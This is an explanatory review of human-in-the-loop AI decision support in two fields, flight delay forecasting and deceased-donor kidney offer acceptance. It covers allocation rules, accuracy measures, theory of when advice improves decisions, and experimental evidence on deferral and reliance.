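# AI decision support with a human in the loop: flight delay prediction and organ transplant assessment

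## The two decisions and the people who make them

Decision support software gives a person a prediction, an explanation or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. The idea is decades old, but the predictions increasingly come from machine learning models, which developers fit to large collections of past cases instead of writing the rules by hand. A system has a human in the loop if a person must decide on its output before any action follows.

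In both air traffic management and transplant medicine, a trained professional has to make a high-stakes decision quickly, with incomplete data, and answer for it afterwards. In aviation, the decision is what to do about a flight that is late or about to be. In transplantation, it is whether to accept a dead donor's organ for a particular patient. The transplant decision is easiest to examine for kidneys in the United States, because the country publishes detailed figures on them every year.

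### One donor kidney

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the American rules for allocating organs from deceased donors. Once a donor hospital goes ahead with a donation, staff from the regional organ procurement organisation (OPO) collect the donor's medical details and enter them into DonorNet, a national computer system. The system then generates the match run, a ranked list of compatible patients, and the OPO offers the organ in that order. According to *Predictive Models for Kidney Offer Acceptance* (Martinez, Nasir and colleagues, 2026), the OPO notifies transplant hospitals in batches until one accepts the organ or none will.

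The match system ranks candidates by fixed rules (OPTN, 2024). It first removes those whose size or blood type rules out the organ, then sorts the rest by the allocation policy for that organ. For kidneys, priority depends mainly on how long the patient's own kidneys have been failing (Lentine, Smith and colleagues, *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*).

A hospital has one hour from the first notification to open the donor's file and enter either a refusal or a "provisional yes". In OPTN's concept paper *Redefining Provisional Yes and the Approach to Organ Offer and Acceptance*, a provisional yes means that the hospital has looked at the offer and wants either the organ or more information about it. Once the OPO has supplied the required donor information, the hospital whose patient is first in line has one hour to give a final answer. Any other hospital with a provisional yes has 30 minutes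 from when it learns that its patient is now first. If a hospital misses the deadline, the OPO may go to the next patient. The amendments through November 2025 in OPTN's *Policies* (2025) do not change these limits. For hearts, the reported decision time is 15 to 30 minutes.

A provisional yes commits a hospital to very little, so hospitals give many of them. Threlkeld, Ashiku and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Kidney Discard With Artificial Intelligence Decision Support*, used interviews to map the whole process. They found that hospitals often enter a provisional yes just to keep their options open, even when they will probably never take the kidney, and that much of the work of placing less desirable kidneys happens after midnight.

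The surgeon or physician responsible for the patient makes the final decision, and the surgeon can still back out up to the moment of transplantation. These late refusals do the most harm because it is then very hard to find another recipient for the organ. OPTN (2023) tried to reduce them by letting a hospital hold only one accepted offer per patient for each organ type, down from two.

Most offers are refused. In the data that Martinez and colleagues analysed, from 2015 to mid-2022, about 105 offers were not accepted for every one that was. The median accepted kidney went to the 18th patient on the list, but the mean position was 665th. So most of these kidneys were placed fairly quickly, while a minority went past hundreds or thousands of patients. Meanwhile, a kidney has no blood supply, which can harm it and gives the next hospital another reason to refuse it.

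OPOs can be tempted to skip down the list to a hospital that is likely to accept the organ. This is called out-of-sequence allocation, and it can reduce the risk of wasting the organ, but it passes over patients at the top of the list. In compliance guidance from August 2025, The Alliance, a body that serves donation and transplant professionals, told OPOs to follow the match run unless an approved exception applies, and said no exceptions for faster placement were then in force. The OPTN's board was still working on the problem in April 2026 (OPTN, 2026).

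### What the surgeon weighs

The surgeon compares transplanting this kidney now with waiting for a possibly better one, which the patient may not stay well enough to receive.

The Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI) is the standard shorthand for a donor kidney's quality. It runs from 0 to 100%, and a higher score means a higher expected risk of failure. A regression formula uses facts about the donor, including age, height, weight, diabetes, high blood pressure and cause of death, to estimate the relative risk that the transplanted kidney will fail. The index then expresses that risk as a percentile among recently recovered kidneys, so a kidney with a KDPI of 85% has a higher expected risk than 85% of them. The formula also included the donor's race and hepatitis C status until OPTN refitted it without them in October 2024.

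Kidneys with the worst KDPI scores do worse than those with the best, but well over half are still working five years after transplant. For transplants done in 2017 to 2019, Lentine and colleagues reported five-year graft survival of 85.1% for a KDPI under 20% and 63.6% for a KDPI of 85% or more. A graft is the transplanted organ, and these figures count a patient's death as a graft loss even if the kidney was still working.

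Surgeons still turn down most of these kidneys. Lentine, Smith and colleagues report in the *OPTN/SRTR 2023 Annual Data Report* that the nonuse rate, the share of kidneys recovered for transplantation that never reach a patient, was 27.9% in 2023, and 72.5% for kidneys with a KDPI of 85% or more. The overall rate was 18.7% in 2012 and rose to 29.3% in 2024. The report's donation chapter (2025) lists 8,258 unused single kidneys for 2023, plus 160 pairs that surgeons had kept joined.

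Some of these kidneys were surely unusable, so not all of that was waste. KDPI also leaves out much that a surgeon cares about. Threlkeld and colleagues list the expected time on ice, biopsy results and the state of the patient's heart among the factors that matter to the decision but are missing from the data modellers use. A surgeon may also have an image of the kidney. Any model trained on the national records lacks this information, and its users need to know that.

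According to the Alliance, the OPTN measures transplant programmes on graft survival at 90 days and one year and, since July 2023, on how readily they accept offers. The acceptance measure gives centres a reason to take risky kidneys that the survival measure gives them a reason to avoid. Syed Ali Husain, a kidney specialist at NYU Langone Health, told the Associated Press in a 2026 article on Boston 25 News that one large study had found a roughly 16-fold variation between centres in how quickly a patient gets a transplant. He attributed this partly to some surgeons having more experience with difficult kidneys.

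For a patient near the top of the list, one refusal may do very little harm, because another offer may come soon. The harm builds up over repeated refusals. Lentine and colleagues report that 3,743 adults left the kidney waiting list in 2024 because they died, and another 4,901 because they had become too sick for a transplant. Nobody can tie any one of those deaths to a particular refusal. A refusal is more immediately serious for the organ, which stays usable for only hours.

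Hearts follow a different pattern, and their low nonuse rate can mislead. Hart, Schladt and Snyder report in the *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* that only 1.9% of recovered hearts went unused in 2024. That figure excludes "nonutilization", where there is consent for donation but nobody recovers the organ. Surgeons normally recover a heart only after a hospital has agreed to take it, so a heart that every hospital refuses usually isn't counted in the nonuse rate.

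### One delayed flight

Sternberg, Soares and colleagues (2017) report in *A Review on Flight Delay Prediction* that 31.1% of flights in the United States ran more than 15 minutes late in 2013. They distinguish a root delay, caused by a new problem such as a storm or a mechanical fault, from delay propagation, where one delay spreads to other flights.

The simplest route for propagation is the aircraft itself. An airliner typically flies several legs a day, and if it arrives late it leaves late, unless there is slack in the schedule. As a rule of thumb:

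next departure delay = max(0, arrival delay − slack) + any new root delay

In a hypothetical example, a morning storm makes an aircraft's first flight 70 minutes late. The schedule allows 55 minutes on the ground between flights, but the ground crew needs only 35, so each stop can absorb 20 minutes of delay. If the pilots make up no time in the air, the next three flights leave 50, 30 and 10 minutes late, and the fifth leaves on time. The total delay is 160 minutes across four flights, although the storm directly affected only the first.

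Pilots and cabin crew may switch to a different aircraft between legs and take the delay with them. A flight that misses its planned take-off or landing time needs a new slot, and Sternberg and colleagues point out that one may not be available. Late flights also bunch together, creating queues that delay other airlines' flights. A delay in one city can therefore be quite hard to predict from conditions there.

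Delay predictions are used mostly in traffic flow management, which matches the number of flights to the capacity of airports and airspace, usually hours ahead. Air traffic controllers work minutes ahead, keeping each aircraft a minimum distance from every other one (at cruising height under radar, commonly five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically). A mistake in separation can kill people, while a mistake in the flow plan wastes time and fuel.

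Flow managers make the decisions with the widest effects. In the United States they work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and in Europe Eurocontrol, an intergovernmental organisation, has the central role. If flow managers expect thunderstorms to halve an airport's landing rate from 5 pm, they can assign later take-off times to flights heading there, so that the aircraft wait at the gate instead of in the air. They can't do this once a flight has left, so for flights from an airport two hours away they have to decide before 3 pm, using a forecast that may turn out wrong.

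The dispatcher is the airline employee who plans flights and follows them until they land. In the United States, the dispatcher shares legal responsibility with the captain for planning, delaying and releasing a flight. In the hours before departure, a dispatcher can choose a route around the weather, add fuel for holding, or agree a delay with the captain. Colleagues in the same operations centre can swap aircraft, call in a reserve crew or cancel the flight. Cancelling a flight can stop its delay from spreading to later flights.

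Controllers and pilots get involved late in the process. A tower controller can change the order of departures, and a controller handling cruising traffic can offer a shortcut or adjust speeds. Pilots can fly somewhat faster or ask for a more direct route, which might recover a few minutes on a short flight. The captain also has the final say on the safety of the flight and can refuse to go.

The usefulness of a delay forecast depends on when it arrives and who receives it. Take-off time delay is the difference between a flight's planned and actual take-off time. A forecast of this delay three hours ahead gives a dispatcher choices, while one made ten minutes ahead, however accurate, is useful mainly to the tower.

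### Where a tool can come in

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, which researchers still use to describe such tools. They split the work into four steps: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Software can take over a lot or a little of each. Both fields already have tools at every step:

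| Step | Air traffic | Transplantation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Surface surveillance displays, which show tower controllers where aircraft are on the ground | DonorNet, which passes the donor's data to hospitals |
| Analysing it | A model that predicts take-off time delay | KDPI |
| Recommending a decision | The FAA's Time Based Flow Management, which proposes times for arriving aircraft to cross set points | The match run, which ranks the patients |
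| Acting | Eurocontrol's slot allocation software, which computes take-off slots and sends them out | Offer filters, which screen out offers that a centre is not expected to want |

The match run is an imperfect fit. It is a recommendation in form, but OPO staff have to follow it, so in practice it is close to a decision. It also doesn't help the surgeon decide whether to accept an offer. A tool for that decision was still at the design stage when Threlkeld and colleagues wrote in 2021. The people they consulted put accepting or declining high-risk kidneys among the top candidates for AI support, along with finding new takers for refused kidneys.

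For the decision step, Parasuraman and his co-authors used a ten-point scale. At level 1 the person gets no help. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time, and at level 10 it acts without any human involvement. In the strict sense, a system has a human in the loop only up to level 5. From level 6 on, a distracted person who does nothing has in effect agreed. By this standard, offer filters are outside the loop, at least for individual offers, because nobody at the centre looks at the kidneys they screen out, though the centre can change its filters.

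### Two ways to score a prediction

Nearly every study of a predictive tool reports how accurate the model is, and readers need to understand two measures to interpret those numbers.

Calibration is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match how often the events actually happen. Suppose a model gives 100 flights a 70% chance of leaving more than 15 minutes late. If about 70 of them do, the model is well calibrated at that value. If only 40 do, a dispatcher who relies on the 70% estimate will cancel or reroute too many flights.

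AUC (area under the curve, which some papers write as AUROC) measures how well a model ranks cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the event happened got a higher score than a randomly chosen case where it didn't. Random scores give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a model scores five kidney offers on the chance of acceptance. The two that hospitals accepted got 0.30 and 0.10, and the three they refused got 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02. The accepted offer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one accepted and one refused offer, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

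A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving all five scores changes the probabilities but leaves the AUC at 0.83, because the order stays the same. Predicting a 1% chance of acceptance for every kidney offer is well calibrated, since about one offer in 106 is accepted, but it is useless for telling offers apart.

When an event is rare, a model can have a high AUC even if most of the cases it flags are wrong, so AUC alone is not enough to judge it. The baseline model of Martinez and colleagues had an AUC of 0.832 for predicting which kidney offers hospitals would accept. But they also measured precision, the share of flagged offers that hospitals accepted. When their best model was set to catch one in ten acceptances, its precision was 21%. That is around twenty times better than picking offers at random, but hospitals would still refuse about four out of five flagged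 offers. The researchers had in mind using such a model to reorder the match run. They concluded that it was not ready for that and called the AUC figures "deceptively high".

### How people find out if they were right

The surgeon and the flow manager both work with little time and uncertain data, and neither can hand responsibility to the software. They differ mainly in what they learn afterwards.

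A flight's delay is known within hours, so an airline can compare each day's predictions with thousands of actual take-offs. If a model starts to go wrong because the schedule has changed, someone can notice within days. The feedback isn't perfect, because people act on the predictions. If flow managers hold flights on the ground for a storm and the evening goes smoothly, the data include the ground delays, but it may be unclear whether the holding prevented congestion or the forecast was wrong.

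The outcome of a kidney transplant takes much longer to learn. The five-year survival figures in the 2024 data are for transplants from 2017 to 2019, and surgical practice, allocation rules and the mix of donors have all changed since. Centres do get earlier signals, such as whether the patient needs dialysis in the first week, but a good early result doesn't guarantee that the kidney will last.

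Declined offers are even harder to evaluate. If the surgeon says no, the kidney may go to someone else, and the registry then records how it did in that recipient. If nobody takes it, there is no graft outcome at all. The records may show that the patient who was first in line later received a transplant or died on the waiting list, but they never show how that patient would have done with the refused kidney. The survival figure for high-KDPI kidneys is limited in the same way, because it covers only the ones that surgeons chose to transplant, and the ones they rejected might have done worse.

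This makes it hard to train or test a model. Threlkeld and colleagues note that evaluations of AI models treat the historical record as the truth because there is nothing to compare it with, even though researchers accept that the record is probably biased. A model that learns to copy past refusals will score well on past data, even if many of those refusals were mistakes.

No single type of study solves all of these problems. Theoretical work can show when advice should improve a decision. Tests on past records can show whether a model would have predicted the delay or the graft failure, but not what a dispatcher or surgeon would have done with the prediction. Interviews and design studies are better for finding out what users and patients want from a tool, and why they might ignore it. Researchers have to run experiments to find out whether people decide better with the tool than without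 it. In some of these, controllers, pilots or clinicians work through simulated cases. Only daily use can show whether delays or the number of unused kidneys fall, and even then other things will have changed in the meantime. Regulators and professional bodies must also decide how much of this evidence a developer has to provide before anyone relies on the tool.

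## Theory: when advice improves a decision

A tool can be more accurate than its user and still do little to improve the user's decisions. Designers usually hope for complementarity, where the person and the tool together decide better than either would alone. Whether this happens depends mostly on what the person does when the tool's advice differs from their own judgment.

### A worked example

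Take a yes-or-no decision whose answer someone can check later, such as whether a flight will miss its take-off slot. Suppose the person is right in 80% of cases, the tool in 85%, and both in 70%. Those three numbers fix everything else. Out of 100 cases:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

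They disagree in 25 cases. In another 5 they share the same wrong answer, and since nothing there alerts the person to a problem, assume those stay wrong. If q is the share of disagreements that end in the right decision, then

accuracy of the pair = 70 + 25q

To beat the tool alone, the pair needs 70 + 25q > 85, which means q > 0.6. The person has to pick the right side in more than 60% of disagreements.

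This is harder than it sounds, because the tool is right in 15 of the 25 disagreements. A person who always defers to the tool gets 60% of them right, and the pair scores 85, the same as the tool alone. A person who never defers scores 80. Flipping a coin at every disagreement scores 82.5 on average, which is better than the person alone but worse than the tool. Perfect judgement would score 95, so in principle the pair could beat the tool by 10 points.

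The pair's score can also be calculated by starting from the tool's 85, adding the overrides that correct an error and subtracting those that introduce one. Suppose the person rejects the tool's answer in 8 of the 10 cases where only the tool is wrong, and in 5 of the 15 where only the tool is right. The pair scores 85 + 8 − 5 = 88. If the person catches the same 8 errors but wrongly rejects 10 good answers, the score is 83. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves the general result that, if the tool is more accurate than the person and the person never changes an answer on which both agree, the pair beats the tool exactly when right overrides outnumber wrong ones.

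Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Doing this most of the time isn't enough. Suppose the person accepts 9 of the 15 good answers and rejects 6 of the 10 bad ones. The person chooses correctly 60% of the time on both kinds of disagreement, but the 6 right overrides and 6 wrong ones cancel out, so the pair is back at 85.

The overlap between the errors matters too. If the accuracies are still 80% and 85%, but the person is right only when the tool is also right, they disagree in 5 cases. The tool is right in all of them, so overriding it can't help. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) gives a similar mathematical result for rules that combine two answers based on each side's confidence. Above a certain correlation between the errors, no such rule can beat the better member. The result doesn't cover discussions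 that lead to a new answer, which can happen when there are more than two options.

### What helps a person pick the right side

People can most obviously improve a decision when they have information that the tool lacks. Threlkeld and colleagues listed several such facts for kidneys, including biopsy results and the state of the patient's heart. A flight dispatcher may have just heard from the gate that a passenger needs a doctor. Psychologists call these "broken leg" cases, after an example by Paul Meehl. A formula may predict quite well whether a man will go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. The danger is that people see such exceptions too often. An unusual fact justifies an override only if it changes the odds and the model doesn't already include it.

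Knowing the tool's weak spots also helps. If a delay model predicts poorly on days with freezing rain, a flow manager who knows this can give less weight to its predictions on those days and follow them on others.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behavior that follows. Too much trust can lead to misuse, where people rely on automation in situations it can't handle, and too little can lead to disuse, where they reject automation that would have helped.

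They also describe three ways in which trust can match or fail to match a tool's ability. Calibration is whether the overall level of trust is right, which is separate from the calibration of a model's probabilities. Resolution is how finely trust separates good performance from bad. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments instead of to the whole system. In the worked example, a user with perfectly calibrated trust but no resolution or specificity would know that the tool wins 60% of disagreements, follow it in every one, and add nothing. To add something, the user needs to trust the tool more in some cases than in others.

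### What gets in the way

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool's output, or to miss what it does not flag, without enough checking. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In transplant assessment, a similar problem might arise with a tool that lists the offers worth a closer look. Staff could accept a bad kidney because it is on the list, or stop looking at kidneys that are not listed.

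More trusting people aren't necessarily worse at noticing when automation fails. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but say this needs more research.

The opposite problem is distrust after visible errors. A dispatcher who checks 40 flights in a shift with a tool that is right 85% of the time should expect to see six mistakes, including some that no human would make. Lee and See distinguish between trust based on how well the automation has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. Trust that rests on only one of these can be volatile. A dispatcher who knows only a tool's track record has little reason to keep trusting it after it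 performs badly for a day.

Checking a disagreement also takes time. A surgeon may have 30 minutes for everything, and checking might mean phoning the organ procurement organisation for biopsy photographs. Lee and See note that trust doesn't fully determine reliance, because people may lack the time to use automation they trust. Lack of time can also push people into always following the tool or always ignoring it. In the worked example, always following it scores 85 and always ignoring it scores 80.

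Which of these problems matters most probably varies a lot. Campagner and colleagues collected data from seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the output of a real or simulated AI tool, and then made a final decision. In three of the studies, the final decisions were more accurate than both the clinicians' first answers and the tool. The clinicians' first answers were more accurate than the tool in those three studies and less accurate in the other four.

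The researchers call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong tool makes people less willing to correct it. I don't think their own counts support this explanation.

In the four failures combined, clinicians whose first answer was wrong kept it in 1,339 of the 2,016 cases (66%) where the tool was right. Clinicians whose first answer was right switched to the tool's wrong answer in only 169 of 1,188 cases (14%). Most of the damage therefore came from ignoring good advice. Asking people to commit to an answer before seeing the tool's output may encourage them to ignore it, so the balance between ignoring good advice and following bad advice could differ in a system that shows its recommendation first.

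### What experiments find on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To average results measured on different scales, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

People and AI systems together did better than people working alone (average g of 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (average g of −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The coin-flipper in the worked example shows the same pattern, doing better than the person but worse than the tool.

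The average effect in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combines two opposite results. Combining people with an AI system beat either alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments, which used the same design for several tasks, found both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI system 73% and the combination 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI system 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the advice, which is plausible, but the meta-analysis can't prove it.

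The −0.23 may not apply directly to surgeons or flow managers, because results varied greatly between experiments and many participants were crowdworkers or students. The baseline is also a little unfair, because picking the higher of two scores sometimes means picking the luckier one. In both air traffic and transplantation, a person has to make the decision, so the comparison with the unaided person matters more, and that result is encouraging.

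Newer work has mostly confirmed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. The review excluded simple predictive models, so it offers little direct evidence about delay or transplant predictions. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

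*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) gives a more hopeful reading of the 2024 meta-analysis. It found that only 10 of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis had told participants the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. People are unlikely to learn a tool's weak spots under those conditions.

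In experiments that explained the AI's output but gave no such feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was 0.3, but its interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). None of the experiments varied the feedback itself, so some other difference between them could explain these results.

If feedback does matter, aviation has a big advantage, because dispatchers get it within hours and surgeons may wait years.

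### When a probability should change an action

So far every error has counted the same, but some errors do more harm than others. Suppose that calling in a reserve crew unnecessarily costs an airline 1 unit, while having no crew when a long delay happens costs 4. If the chance of a long delay is p, calling the crew has an expected cost of 1 − p and waiting has an expected cost of 4p. Calling is cheaper once p is above 0.2, even if a long delay is still unlikely.

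Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, apply this reasoning to out-of-sequence allocation, where the choice is whether to keep offering a kidney down the match run or flag it for faster placement elsewhere. Let p be the chance that someone in the first 100 places on the match run will accept it.

If the kidney stays in sequence and nobody in those 100 places takes it, the cost is 1, because it is now in real danger of going unused. The expected cost of staying is therefore 1 − p. If the kidney leaves the sequence although someone would have taken it, patients have lost their turn for nothing, and the cost is β. The expected cost of leaving is βp. Staying is the better choice when

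1 − p ≤ βp, or p ≥ 1/(1 + β)

The main analysis uses β = 0.5, which treats needlessly skipping patients as half as bad as leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the queue. The threshold is then 1/1.5, or 2/3. It would be 1/2 with β = 1 and 1/3 with β = 2.

Data cannot determine β, because it is a judgement about fairness and waste. A value of 0.5 is also quite permissive. In the test data, 65.5% of kidneys were accepted within the first 100 places, slightly below the threshold. Someone who knew only that rate would minimise the expected cost by sending every kidney out of sequence.

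Advice can improve the decision only if it moves the coordinator's estimate across the 2/3 threshold. If a prediction lowers the estimate from 0.9 to 0.8, the kidney stays in sequence either way. Calibration also matters, because probabilities that are consistently too low would put many kidneys below the threshold. Pollack and colleagues adjusted their models to correct for this, and on the test kidneys the average gap between predicted and observed rates was about one percentage point or less.

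### When the evidence is too weak to act

A model's probability, p, is an estimate. A tool defers when its evidence is too weak to recommend an action, and a person decides instead. To test for this, Pollack and colleagues put an interval around p and check whether the best action is the same at both ends.

| Interval | p | Cost of staying | Cost of leaving | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
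| 0.58 to 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.29 | Leave |
| | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.32 | Leave |
| 0.60 to 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Leave |
| | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.36 | Stay |

The interval from 0.58 to 0.64 lies wholly below 2/3, so leaving the sequence is better wherever the true value falls within it. The interval from 0.60 to 0.72 contains the threshold, so the evidence doesn't determine the action and the tool should defer. Even an interval as wide as 0.10 to 0.50 would determine the action, because it also lies wholly below 2/3.

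The researchers used national match-run records from 2016 to 2019 and from 2023 to mid-2025, covering 143,821 kidneys. They built two models from human-readable rules: a single decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a much larger collection of trees. They calculated a 99% interval for each rule using kidneys that had not been used to create it. For example, one tree rule covers kidneys with a KDPI above 90.5% and heavy scarring of their filters. Its interval for early acceptance is 3.2% to 6.7%, so those kidneys should leave the sequence.

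The system recommends an action if both models choose it, or if one chooses it and the other abstains. It defers if both abstain or they contradict each other. On 21,574 test kidneys, both models chose the same action for 79.4%, and only one model chose an action for another 14.2%. Readable rules therefore resolved 93.5% of cases (the two figures sum to 93.6% because of rounding), and the system deferred on the other 6.5%.

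The system chose the action that fitted the recorded outcome for 80.2% of kidneys. XGBoost, a more complex model that is hard to interpret, did so for 81.5%, and a rule based on KDPI alone did so for 73.9%. The readable rules also flagged 70.1% of the kidneys with a KDPI below 85% that had gone unused.

Those are good results for rules that a clinician can inspect, but "resolved" means only that the estimate of p is good enough to act on. The chosen action may still be more likely than not to mismatch the outcome. If p is known to be exactly 0.6, for example, the best action is to leave the sequence, even though six in ten such kidneys would have been accepted early. Where only the decision tree settled the action, the choice fitted the outcome for just 56.5% of kidneys.

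The published error rates also imply that the policy would send roughly 8,000 of the 21,574 kidneys out of sequence, and that about 2,400 of those would have been accepted within the first 100 places. The policy would therefore skip many patients unnecessarily, and whether that is acceptable depends on the choice of β.

### Checking the rules with a language model

Since past refusals may have been mistakes, Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 compare the 113 rules behind the recommendations with medical literature it found itself. The agent recommended keeping 62 rules, referring 43 to physicians and considering reversing 8. All eight reversals would keep kidneys in sequence where the rules had sent them out of sequence.

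Six of the eight rules concern kidneys from donors with high creatinine, a blood marker of poor kidney function. The agent cited studies suggesting that kidneys with this kind of sudden injury can do well after transplant. But the researchers had told it to prioritise these rules for reconsideration, so this is hardly an independent discovery. They present the audit as a proof of concept, and clinicians have not validated it.

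The reversals also have a logical problem, because the model predicts whether hospitals will accept a kidney early, not whether the kidney is good. For one of the six rules, the interval for early acceptance is 15.8% to 53.4%. If those kidneys are fine, hospitals have been wrong to refuse them, but keeping them in sequence won't help unless hospitals change their behaviour. Until then, it could leave good kidneys stuck in the queue. The researchers acknowledge, for a similar rule, that early acceptance would depend on clinicians acting on the new research.

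### What the kidney study can't show

No human expert took part in the test. When the system deferred a kidney, XGBoost decided in the expert's place. The study therefore shows how decisions can be divided between two kinds of model, but not whether a coordinator or surgeon would decide well on the deferred 6.5%.

Nobody knows, either, what would have happened to the kidneys if they had taken a different route. The researchers excluded donors whose records showed out-of-sequence placement, so that the data would reflect the standard process. That makes sense for predicting early acceptance, but it removes the cases that might have shown whether faster placement works. The projection that about 3,700 of the kidneys unused in 2023 could have been targeted for faster placement is best read as an upper limit on what this tool might save, because flagging a kidney doesn't guarantee that it will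 be transplanted. About a fifth of the test kidneys that were not accepted early were eventually accepted further down the list anyway.

### Who gets the deferred cases

A serious objection to deferral in general is that it leaves the person with the hardest cases and less practice overall, because the tool handles the routine ones. A coordinator who used to decide on 200 kidneys a year would decide on 13 if the tool deferred only 6.5% of them, and would no longer see the easy cases that teach someone what a normal kidney looks like.

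One reply is that the deferred cases needn't be the hardest. In the kidney study, XGBoost was right on 70.4% of the deferred kidneys, compared with about 65% of those where only one readable model had settled the action. It was right on 85.3% of the kidneys where both readable models agreed, so the objection still holds in a weaker form. But a case that is hard for a model may be easy for a person, for example when the records are unclear but the answer is obvious to someone with the biopsy in front of them.

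It may be better to ask the person for a missing fact than for the whole decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes a case where a model has one fact, such as vital signs, and a person can supply another, such as the patient's medical history. The right answer depends on the combination, and either fact alone is no better than a coin toss. Handing the whole decision to the person therefore doesn't improve accuracy, while giving the missing fact to the model makes it right every time. Real cases are less extreme, since a surgeon can usually read the donor's file too. But supplying one biopsy result is quicker than doing a full review, and it relies less on skills that may have faded.

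The tool can also take into account how well the person is currently performing. In the standard theory, a system should defer to the expert when the expert is more likely to be right than the model, which is a different test from the interval rule in the kidney study. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that most such systems assume the expert's reliability never changes. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Their method tracks whether the expert's recent decisions were right and defers less when performance drops. It beat the standard approach in tests with simulated experts.

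This method deals with tiredness better than with lost skill, because sending fewer cases to someone who is out of practice protects current decisions but gives them even less practice. It also requires fairly quick feedback on whether the expert was right, which is realistic for flight delays but much less so for kidneys.

An organisation could instead send people a random sample of the cases the tool has already settled. This would take some staff time and might reduce accuracy, but it would keep people in practice and show whether they still do better than the tool on any type of case. It is unclear how large the sample would have to be, and the experiments in the meta-analyses can't be used to determine this because they don't establish what happens to people's skills over the long term.

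## Flight delay predictions tested on past records

Airlines and aviation authorities hold records of millions of past flights, so developers can easily test a delay model. They train it on some of the flights, use it to predict the delays of others, and compare the predictions with what happened. The score depends heavily on what the model is built to predict, what information it gets and which flights the developers keep for the test.

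### Choosing what to predict

Departure delay usually means how late an aircraft leaves the gate. Take-off time delay also includes the taxi to the runway and any queue there. A model can instead predict only the delay that flow managers impose by giving a flight a later slot.

In *Dynamically forecasting airline departure delay probability distributions for individual flights*, Beltman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) predicted departure delay in minutes for an international airline's flights from its hub. The airline's dispatchers usually settle the fuel about 90 minutes before departure. If they underestimate the delay, the aircraft may carry too little fuel to speed up and save passengers' connections, while overestimating it means burning extra fuel to carry unneeded weight.

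Other studies turn the delay into a yes-or-no question. Zhou (2025), in *Integrating Delay-Absorption Capability into Flight Departure Delay Prediction*, predicted whether a flight would leave more than 15 minutes late. Shelke, Shelke and colleagues (2026), in *FlightSense*, predicted whether it would arrive at least 15 minutes late. Yes-or-no predictions are simple to score, but they treat a 20-minute delay the same as a three-hour delay.

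*Prediction of ATFM impact for individual flights* (Mas-Pujol and Delgado, 2024) covers only air traffic flow management (ATFM) restrictions in Europe. In one airline's 2018 data, restrictions applied to about a third of roughly 200,000 flights, and 31% of the restricted flights got a delay of zero. Even flights with zero delay need monitoring, because a restricted flight must take off between 5 minutes before and 10 minutes after its assigned time. If it misses that window, the next free slot may be much later.

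### What the model can know at each hour

Little information is available for predicting delays the day before a flight. *Pre-Tactical Flight-Delay and Turnaround Forecasting with Synthetic Aviation Data* (2025) reports that models using only schedule information explained 10% to 30% of the variation in departure delays (R² of 0.10 to 0.30). When Mas-Pujol and Delgado added traffic and weather forecasts to the schedule and basic facts about the airports, accuracy at predicting which flights would face a restriction rose from 71% to 82%.

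On the day of a flight, the most useful predictor of delay is usually whether the aircraft is already running late. The first version of FlightSense used mainly the date, route and airline, and had an AUC of 0.732. The second version added the aircraft's earlier flights, including its last arrival delay and its scheduled time on the ground, and the AUC rose to 0.875. Part of that gain comes from the hour of departure, which the second version also added, but the four most important inputs in the final model all describe the aircraft's sequence of flights.

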